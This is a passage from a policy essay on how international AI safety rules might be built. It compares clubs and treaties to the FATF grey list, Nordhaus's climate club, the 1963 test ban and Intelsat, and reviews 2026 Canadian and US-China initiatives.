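The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts more pressure on outsiders. G7 leaders created it in July 1989, and it issued forty recommendations nine months later. It added eight more on terrorist financing within about seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has forty members, including the European Commission, and works by consensus. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised, through nine regional bodies, to follow its standards.

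A country reaches the FATF's "grey list", officially its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, in several steps:

1. Assessors from other countries grade its laws against the forty recommendations and judge how well those laws work in practice.
2. Bad enough results trigger a review. Under the rules for the round of assessments that began in 2013, one trigger was a failing grade on twenty or more recommendations.
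3. The country usually gets a year to fix the problems.
4. If it doesn't, the FATF's plenary, which meets three times a year, can put the country on the list with an agreed plan and deadlines.
5. The country comes off the list after completing the plan and passing an inspection visit.

The FATF asks its members to punish countries on its "black list", which in 2025 contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, but not those on its grey list. Grey-listing works mainly through private banks, which treat transactions with a listed country as riskier and so ask more questions, charge more or refuse the business. EU law adds to the pressure, because the EU normally puts grey-listed countries on its own list of high-risk states, and its banks must then check their customers more closely.

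The cost to a listed country can be large. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper covering 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Using data from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, but that the number they sent did not change.

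But *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows*, a 2017 study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, found no clear sign that the FATF's lists drove money away. The estimates are hard to compare because they cover different countries and lists. The 7.6 per cent figure may also be too high, because countries tend to be listed when their governments are already in difficulty, which could scare off investors anyway.

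The effect on legislation is clearer. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted ones, especially where their economies depended more on foreign finance. By late 2024, more than eighty countries had left the list after making reforms.

But changing laws is easier than reducing crime. In a 2022 review of its own work, the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet 97 per cent of the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on preventing money laundering in the private sector. An AI club that graded countries on their testing laws could easily end up the same way, with new laws almost everywhere and few competent tests.

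The FATF also applies the list unequally to its members. It has grey-listed Türkiye and South Africa, both members, but never the United States. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States a failing grade for letting people hide who owns American companies. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) explains why rules on bank capital needed less coercion than rules on money laundering. Foreign investors and trading partners may distrust banks that hold too little capital, so a country has a selfish reason to copy the main financial centres' rules. Lax controls on money laundering attract business, however, so a small state may profit from them until others apply pressure.

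AI probably has elements of both. Customers want reliable models, which gives developers a reason to follow credible reliability tests. Developers gain much less from a test that delays a release because the model might help strangers build a weapon. A country that doesn't require such tests could attract developers.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus made the formal case for penalising outsiders in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Climate agreements face the problem that Olson described, with each country hoping that others will pay. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. To make staying out expensive, they would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon a product contained.

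A country's decision comes down to a comparison, which one can simplify as follows:

join if t × X > c

Here t is the tariff, X is the country's yearly exports to club members, and c is the net yearly cost of following the club's rules. Each large member that joins makes the next one easier to recruit, because it raises X for the countries that export to it. Suppose a country exports $50 billion of goods to members, the tariff is 3 per cent and following the rules would cost $2 billion. The tariff costs it at most $1.5 billion, so it stays out. If another large trading partner then joins and the country's exports to members rise to $80 billion, the tariff costs up to $2.4 billion and joining becomes cheaper.

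Nordhaus tested the idea in a computer model that divided the world into fifteen regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent:

| Tariff and carbon price | Predicted participation |
|---|---|
| No tariff, any of the prices | No stable club |
| A few per cent, at $25 a tonne or less | All or nearly all regions |
| Up to 10 per cent, at $100 a tonne | Many regions stay out |

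A modest tariff can get outsiders to follow a modest rule, but not one that is very expensive to follow. The threat is credible because members can impose a small tariff without hurting themselves. A large group of buyers can even gain from one, since it pushes down the price they pay for imports.

Nordhaus's model has an important gap because it assumes that outsiders would not retaliate. He proposed changing trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but that would itself require a very large agreement. The climate club that the G7 launched in December 2022 left out the tariff. A large outsider can also threaten tariffs of its own, as the United States did against countries that supported the shipping carbon price.

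The Montreal Protocol is one encouraging precedent. Starting in 1990, it made its members ban imports of ozone-destroying chemicals from countries that had not joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett credits these restrictions with much of the treaty's success in attracting members. However, the restrictions covered a small group of products, most of the main producers had joined from the start, and poorer countries received money to help them comply.

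### Canada's technology stability board

Canada has proposed applying the financial model to AI. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, ran the central banks of Canada and then Britain, and became chair of the FSB in 2011, according to The Logic. In mid-September 2026, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense.

Talks with other governments began within days. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, raised the subject with G20 countries on 18 September and with G7 counterparts on 22 September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. When reporters asked a day later whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to domestic legislation and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on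 safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

Canada signed the Paris Declaration in November. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that month, Carney called the absence of global AI governance "an enormous risk" and suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that Canada, in its account of a meeting with President Xi, promised closer cooperation but named no coordinating body or timetable.

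On 3 December Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Eleven weeks after Carney's first remarks, Canada does not appear to have announced a charter, a list of members or a budget. That isn't unusually slow. The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, first met in April 1999, six months after the G7 asked a German central banker to design it. But the G7 had already agreed that it wanted something, whereas White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

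The proposal also combines two jobs, coordinating regulators and testing models. The FSB shares information, identifies gaps and asks national regulators to fill them, but it has never approved a financial product. A board that evaluated models before release would work more like a drug regulator and would need laboratories, security clearances and access to unreleased models. Governments could set up an AI version of the FSB with a communiqué and a small staff, but it would have nobody to coordinate until its members had their own AI regulators. The testing body would be more useful but much harder to create, because somebody would have to give it the right to see the models.

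### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, sets out a more detailed scheme with a penalty built in. It would create an International AI Organization that certified whole jurisdictions, not companies or individual models:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country must oversee civilian AI.
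2. Each country writes those standards into its own law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country's oversight meets the standards and, if it does, certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods from uncertified ones if AI went into making them.
5. They can also refuse to export important inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

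Certifying the regulator means that international inspectors would examine a country's laws, staff and records, while its own officials dealt with the companies. Governments that don't want foreigners inside their laboratories might find this easier to accept. But it could also allow a government that wanted its developers to win to run a convincing inspectorate and still overlook violations.

Trager and colleagues borrowed from the FATF and from the UN agencies for shipping and aviation. The United States has run its own version in aviation since 1992. Its aviation regulator judges whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new routes to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and regained its rating in September 2023. For those 28 months, none of its airlines could add routes to their most important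 foreign market, regardless of which were at fault. That gave them all a strong reason to press their government to improve.

The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI. An aircraft has a registration and lands at an airport, but a customs officer can't tell whether AI helped design a pump or write the software inside it. As companies use AI for more of their work, "goods that embody AI" could cover nearly everything a country exports. The penalty would then amount to a general trade embargo, which few governments would dare impose on a major economy. Limiting the ban to AI services, or to products that contain a frontier model, would be more credible but put less pressure on outsiders.

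So far the scheme has influenced researchers more than governments. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites it in a survey of the tools that regulators still lack, including ways to verify claims about a model without exposing confidential details. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, also cites it but instead recommends a treaty requiring oversight above a compute threshold, with a network of AI safety institutes that could pause dangerous projects.

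No country has adopted jurisdictional certification for AI, although the United States briefly tried the export half on its own. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced American chips. Eighteen close partners would have faced few limits, while most other countries would have faced caps unless their data centres met American security conditions. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Because the rule had no shared organisation or standards behind it, one government could drop it within months.

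### A network without a centre

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet policy, doubts that AI needs a central institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), Komaitis supports the demand for testing in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models but questions its proposal for a new international institution.

The argument starts from the internet, which no single organisation runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let networks exchange data, regional registries hand out network addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Each has a narrow job, and the system grew as new problems arose.

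Computer security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. The United States then set up a coordination centre, but it did not become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments formed their own response teams, which have shared information since 1990 through a forum called FIRST.

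For AI, Komaitis wants governments to build expertise at institutes in many places and then connect them. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a danger in a local language that one in California would miss. The institutes would need common methods, so that a test in London could be compared with one in Nairobi. They would also need accreditation, secure ways to share sensitive findings and controlled access to models. Komaitis mainly worries that governments will otherwise depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need.

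A network of this kind already exists. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members compare testing methods and don't set rules. In joint exercises they have run the same tests on the same models, including tests in different languages and tests of AI agents. They found that small choices, such as how to score an answer, could change the results.

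This is useful groundwork, and it avoided most of the delays of a UN process. US membership also makes it one of the few AI clubs with access to the leading developers' home government. But China is not a member, and most of the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Office can demand information about models on the European market and fine their developers.

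The internet comparison is limited because the incentives differ. A network operator that ignored the basic standards couldn't exchange data with anyone, so operators follow them without inspectors or fines. Adoption is much slower when a standard mainly protects other people. In 2000 the engineering task force recommended that networks block outgoing traffic with a forged sender address, a common tool in attacks. Filtering takes the operator time and protects strangers, and many networks still don't do it. A safety test that delays a profitable model is more like that recommendation than like the standards that keep the internet connected.

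Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes and found that a central body can gain efficiency and political power but may become slow and brittle, and that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than leaving the work divided. For now, that risk favours a network, which governments can change easily. A network can establish that a model is dangerous, but it still needs someone with legal power to keep that model off the market.

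### When the United States or China stays out

The financial clubs had two advantages that an AI club would not automatically have. They included the main financial centres from the start, and their members could already give orders to banks. A bank that wants to trade in dollars needs access to the American banking system, so a warning that American banks take seriously matters almost everywhere. When the Basel Committee agreed on a ratio, each member enforced it at home under existing powers or asked its legislature for a modest change in the law.

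China joined the Basel Committee only in 2009, and its absence did little harm to the 1988 accord because its banks then did little business abroad. Its position in AI is very different, but a club with the United States and without China would still cover roughly 85 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and could limit exports of chips and access to American models. G7 leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could make access to chips and models a benefit of membership.

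Such a club would have less influence over Chinese developers. Several of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish models that anyone can download and run. A government can stop local companies from selling a service based on such a model, but it can't put a tariff on a file that people copy for free. American developers could also object to strict rules on the grounds that their Chinese rivals would not have to follow them.

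A club without the United States could include most of the world's customers for AI but almost none of the leading developers. If the other G7 members, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Australia and India agreed to admit only tested models, an American company would have to comply or lose a great deal of revenue. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes how EU rules spread this way when a company finds it cheaper to meet the strictest standard everywhere than to make separate products.

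For AI, the effect depends on what the rule covers. One training run serves every market, so a company that had to protect a model from theft during training would probably do so for all markets at once. But companies can release the finished model country by country. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, while releasing them elsewhere. A club's testing rule could likewise delay a model's release in member countries but not in others. If a company used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratories, the club would have no sale to block.

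Tariffs would work badly against a country as large as the United States, which exported about $2.1 trillion of goods in 2024 and imported about $3.3 trillion. Even if every other country joined the club and charged a 3 per cent tariff, the United States would lose at most $63 billion a year. It could respond by charging 3 per cent on its own imports, which would be worth up to $99 billion a year. Some members also depend on American military protection, which gives them another reason not to impose the tariff.

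The other countries do control some important supplies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI processors need. A club that included both countries could refuse to supply anyone who rejected its standards, as Trager and colleagues suggest. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate through the same supply chain.

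The club's members also depend on outsiders. In June 2026 an American export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Carney compared the danger of relying on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Such shutdowns give other governments a reason to build a club, but they also show that the largest outsider could cut off members' access to models.

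Legal powers are an easier problem, because members can pass their own laws without waiting for anyone else. Those laws would probably still exempt military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security, like the one in the EU's AI Act, recur across the countries it covers. A club built on such laws would cover the models that companies sell but have little control over those that governments use in secret.

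A club of customers may do better by offering developers easier access to its markets. At present a company could face separate tests and paperwork in the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada. If members agreed on one test and accepted one another's results, a developer could enter all of those markets after a single evaluation. Drug regulators in the EU and the United States already have a similar arrangement. Since 2019 they have accepted each other's inspections of most medicine factories, which spares companies duplicate visits without creating a new organisation. The institutes' network has begun work on common testing methods, so this kind of agreement could start with a few willing regulators and would not need consent from the United States or China.

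## Could the states that build frontier AI agree first and admit others later?

The countries where frontier developers work can give them orders, while a club of customers can only make demands. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power. If they agreed on a rule, perhaps with a few other governments, they could apply it to almost all frontier training and let other countries join later. Such a small negotiation would also avoid the long waits to choose chairs and set session dates that slow down a large body.

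### Admitting the most willing first

Political scientists usually expect a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states join) and its depth (how much it changes what they do). In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that admitting members in sequence makes this trade-off much less severe. They noted that most international organisations start small and add members, and offered a theory of why founders might do this deliberately, admitting states that want more cooperation before those that want less.

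A simplified version of the argument uses the earlier scale of inspection strictness, where 0 means no rule. Suppose five states have ideals of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. If all five negotiate by consensus, the strictest rule they can agree on is 6, because the state at 3 prefers no rule to anything stricter. If the states at 7, 8 and 9 start alone, they can settle on 8, then offer membership on those terms. The state at 5 joins because 8 is closer to its ideal than 0 is, but the state at 3 stays out because 0 is closer to its ideal. The result is four members with a rule of 8, instead of five with a rule of 6.

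Whether the founders' agreed rule lasts then depends on how members vote. Under consensus, the newcomer can't loosen it because the older members would object. A simple majority lets later entrants weaken it. If the states at 5 and 3 both joined, the middle member's ideal would fall from 8 to 7, and a majority could relax the rule to 7.

Downs and colleagues checked their claims against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The argument about the EU, the best-known example, is that the six founders could integrate deeply in the 1950s because less enthusiastic countries were not part of the negotiations (Gilligan 2004). Countries that joined later had to adopt the existing laws first, and by 2004 these filled about 80,000 pages.

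Trade provides some supporting evidence. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, were each most effective when they had the fewest members. As more countries joined, the effect faded and eventually lost statistical significance. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since the later members also differed from the earlier ones in wealth and in how far they had to open their markets.

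Gilligan argued that admitting more states weakens an agreement only when every member must follow the same policy, and that if commitments can differ, a reluctant state can join without weakening anyone else's. An AI treaty could use this approach for countries without frontier developers, which might promise only to report incidents and control their chips. It wouldn't work for a reluctant country with several frontier developers, because a lighter commitment for that country would defeat the treaty's purpose.

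The main difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that the states that matter most are among the least willing. In Europe, the states that mattered most, France and West Germany, were among the most willing. In AI, most of the governments that asked for mandatory testing in September 2026 had no frontier developers. If the state at 3 in the example were the United States, the four-member agreement would be strict but cover little frontier training. Downs and colleagues' argument does not support starting with unwilling states, and the best precedent for doing so is a nuclear treaty between enemies.

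### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In March 1954 radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the following month. A UN subcommittee of five governments discussed the idea for several years without result. On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, opened separate talks in Geneva, and they soon paused testing while they negotiated.

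The test-ban talks stalled over inspections. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded this as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Geneva conference broke up in January 1962 after more than 350 meetings. A larger committee took over but made no more progress. By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering up to three.

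The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had meanwhile frightened both governments. Within a few months in 1963 they reached an agreement:

| Date in 1963 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June | President Kennedy announces talks in Moscow and suspends American tests in the atmosphere |
| 2 July | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offers a ban that leaves out underground tests |
| 15 July | American, British and Soviet negotiators meet in Moscow |
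| 25 July | They initial the final text |
| 5 August | The three foreign ministers sign it |
| 8 August | The treaty opens for signature by all other states |
| 24 September | The United States Senate consents by 80 votes to 19 |
| 10 October | The treaty enters into force |

The negotiators needed only ten days in Moscow because the governments had already given up on the hardest part, a ban that required inspections. The treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own aircraft and monitoring stations. The negotiators also had an existing text to work from, as did the experts who wrote the nuclear accident convention after Chernobyl. Britain and the United States had proposed a similar partial ban in August 1962.

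Other countries could join but could not change the terms, and more than a hundred signed within months. Washington, London and Moscow each accepted signatures separately to avoid disputes over which governments counted as states. East Germany signed in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington. An AI treaty might need a similar arrangement, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China does not recognise its government.

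The treaty shows that rivals can write a binding rule quickly, but having few parties does not guarantee it. The same three governments had failed for almost five years. They succeeded after a crisis changed what they wanted and they narrowed the ban to what each could check for itself.

Released models are the closest equivalent to atmospheric nuclear tests, because any government can obtain one and evaluate it. Training inside a company's data centre is more like an underground test, because satellites can show the buildings and cooling equipment but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A first agreement without foreign inspectors could therefore cover released models, but would do little about models that companies use only internally.

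### When a treaty names the states that must ratify

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification by only the three governments that wrote it to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also bans underground tests, needs ratification by 44 states named in an annex. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

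Several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, insisted on the list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could still test. India objected that the clause was an attempt to force it into the treaty, and blocked consensus at the Geneva conference that had negotiated the text. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996 but could not make India ratify.

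By the end of 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, including 35 of the 44 on the list. The nine missing ones were:

- the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which had signed but not ratified
- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023
- India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed

Any one of these nine can stop the treaty from entering into force, even for the 178 states that accepted it. A named state also has a reason to wait for the others. China can postpone its decision until the United States ratifies, and Pakistan until India does, and neither loses anything by waiting.

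If every state named in a treaty must ratify it, the treaty becomes much less likely to enter into force as more states are named. If each state had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, a treaty that named three would enter into force 73 per cent of the time, and one that named 44 would do so about 1 per cent of the time. If any 35 of the 44 were enough, the treaty would enter into force 99 per cent of the time.

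Other nuclear treaties have used clauses between these extremes:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | From opening for signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 named states | 2 months |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | Every state in the region, among other conditions, unless a ratifying state waives them for itself | 2 years 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 named states and any 40 others | 1 year 8 months |
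| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, has the most useful clause for a group that cannot wait for everyone. It let each state waive the conditions for the treaty's entry into force, so willing states could start without binding reluctant ones. Mexico and others waived the conditions and were soon bound by the treaty. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, so the treaty did not apply to it until 1994.

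The entry clause was one reason the comprehensive ban failed. Another was that the United States Senate rejected it in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts about detecting violations. A simpler entry clause would not have bound the United States, but it would have put the treaty into force among the other ratifiers, including Britain and France, and allowed on-site inspections to begin. The treaty's preparatory organisation already runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force.

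If an AI treaty could take effect only after the United States and China had ratified it, either could block it, but neither would have to accept limits before the other did. Also requiring ratification by every country with a promising AI company would repeat the mistake of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty could require ratification by those two and any ten others, so that no third country could delay its entry into force.

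### Where the United States and China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Beijing meeting, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

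After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments published almost identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but it would matter in a treaty, which would have to define what it covers.

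The incident channel could become the most practical result. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in November as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, and said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, either side could decide that its own incident was not serious enough to report.

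The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced warmer language but no published rule. Trump told NBC that both countries favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but conceded that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is still a political promise that neither country can easily check.

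The United States and China remain far apart in public on international AI rules. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to the press pool report in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı instead reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). The difference matters because Trump might still accept a deal with China if he objects only to global bodies, but would not if he objects to all strong rules.

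At the same meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But China's organisation, WAICO, is not known to place any limits on developers, and nobody has yet tested China's support for rules by proposing that foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory. In September Trump claimed that China shared the American wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026), but Xi called for safeguards at the White House the same day (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

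The rivalry also continues in trade policy. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A cap on frontier training would require Washington to give up part of that defence.

China and the United States held their first session about four months after agreeing to talk, while the UN took almost two years. But like the UN's members, they have agreed only to exchange views, not to negotiate a binding rule. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments described different outcomes after the May summit, and called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps leaders hold a successful summit, but it would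 leave inspectors with nothing definite to enforce.

### Treaty designs that begin with a small core

The most detailed plan for an agreement led by the two powers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with draft articles and an explanation of each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its members would:

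- ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and monitor those above 10²²
- move large groups of AI chips, starting at the equivalent of about 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, into facilities that inspectors can monitor
- prohibit research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify

A joint technical body would verify compliance. Members would restrict access to chips for states outside the coalition, and could act against any country, inside or outside the agreement, that seemed to be building superintelligence. The draft includes cyber operations and the destruction of hardware among the possible measures.

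MIRI's plan depends on both leading powers, because either could make the limits pointless by staying out. Each could therefore keep the agreement from starting, whatever its entry clause said. The limits would also be strict. The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computation that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They favour extensive inspections, whereas the negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out anything that would have required them. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, this is the more complete solution, but states would have to settle the hardest question first.

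Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a different model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They consider how countries might jointly build artificial general intelligence by following the example of Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Its interim agreement entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Governments had votes in proportion to their investment, which gave the American member 61 per cent, but on important decisions it also needed partners with at least another 12.5 per cent.

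Intelsat began mainly with American allies and grew to more than a hundred members. Under permanent terms that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The founders kept control while the project was new and gave some of it up as others joined. However, the Soviet Union stayed out and helped create a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Competing projects to build superintelligence could be much more dangerous than the two satellite systems, which did little harm to each other. The weighted votes that would attract the United States would probably keep China away.

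An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023) by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would ban rival projects. A restricted group of states would run the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would share the benefits among the states that signed. Members could impose the ban at home but, like MIRI's coalition, they would need some way to impose it on a powerful country that refused to join.

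### Deadlock between two

In a core group of two, neither member can outvote the other. If the United States insists on intrusive inspections and China refuses them, the talks can stop as completely as the Geneva conference did in 1962. A crisis in Taiwan or a dispute over chips could also halt them for reasons unconnected with AI. The September session took place inside trade consultations, so a breakdown in trade talks could easily stop the AI dialogue too. In a larger forum, other governments can at least keep working while two members quarrel.

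The same two governments can veto an effective rule in any forum, so negotiating alone adds no new obstacle and removes many others. But it can also make agreement harder to reach, because third countries sometimes provide help that rivals can't give each other. In the test-ban talks, Britain pressed a hesitant Washington to continue and helped draft the partial ban. In AI talks, neutral states could host inspectors or provide experts whom both sides trust. A core of five or six states might therefore work better than a core of two, as long as the extra members have something to contribute.

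Deadlock is also less likely if the powers begin with duties that demand little of them, such as reporting incidents. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, describes the September agreements on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Such contacts can continue even if relations between the two leaders sour. But they may also become a substitute for limits, with governments citing them whenever someone asks for a treaty.

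### Rules that suit the rule-makers

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned the nuclear tests that frightened the public but allowed underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union still wanted. Both countries moved their testing underground, and more than two thirds of all nuclear tests in history took place after 1963. China, which was about to test its first bomb, called the treaty a fraud. China had some reason for suspicion, since Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme.

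The treaty also gave the three original governments a veto over amendments. A majority of the parties must approve any change, and that majority must include all three. In 1991, other members called a conference to extend the ban to underground tests, but American and British opposition was enough to block the extension.

An agreement between today's AI powers could have similar faults. They might ban the release of powerful models that anyone can download but exempt military systems. The ban would protect the public from some misuse, and it would also protect American companies from cheap competition. China would have an interest in exempting surveillance. The United States and China might both accept a compute limit for newcomers that their own companies had already passed.

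A rule that serves its founders' interests can still benefit other countries. The 1963 test ban treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had harmed people in countries that took no part in the talks. The better remedy is to make the founders' privileges temporary. For example, a treaty could let the first members control amendments for five years, then require separate majorities of AI-developing states and of all other states. The founders might refuse such a clause, but they would be more likely to accept it at the start, when they need others to join, than after they have become used to a veto.

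### Countries outside the core

France and China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. It therefore took seventeen years for the treaty's ban on atmospheric tests to cover every nuclear power in practice.

AI is likely to spread faster. Suppose that the core caps its training runs, and that an outside developer can afford runs only a hundredth as large. If better algorithms still triple effective compute each year, the time the outsider needs to catch up is:

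years = log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2

With runs a tenth as large, the outsider would need only 2.1 years. This estimate is probably too short if most algorithmic progress comes from companies inside the core, because the cap would slow their research too. It is too long if the outsider buys more chips or copies a stolen model. France, South Korea and the Gulf states already have serious AI projects, so the core could not safely assume that nobody else would try.

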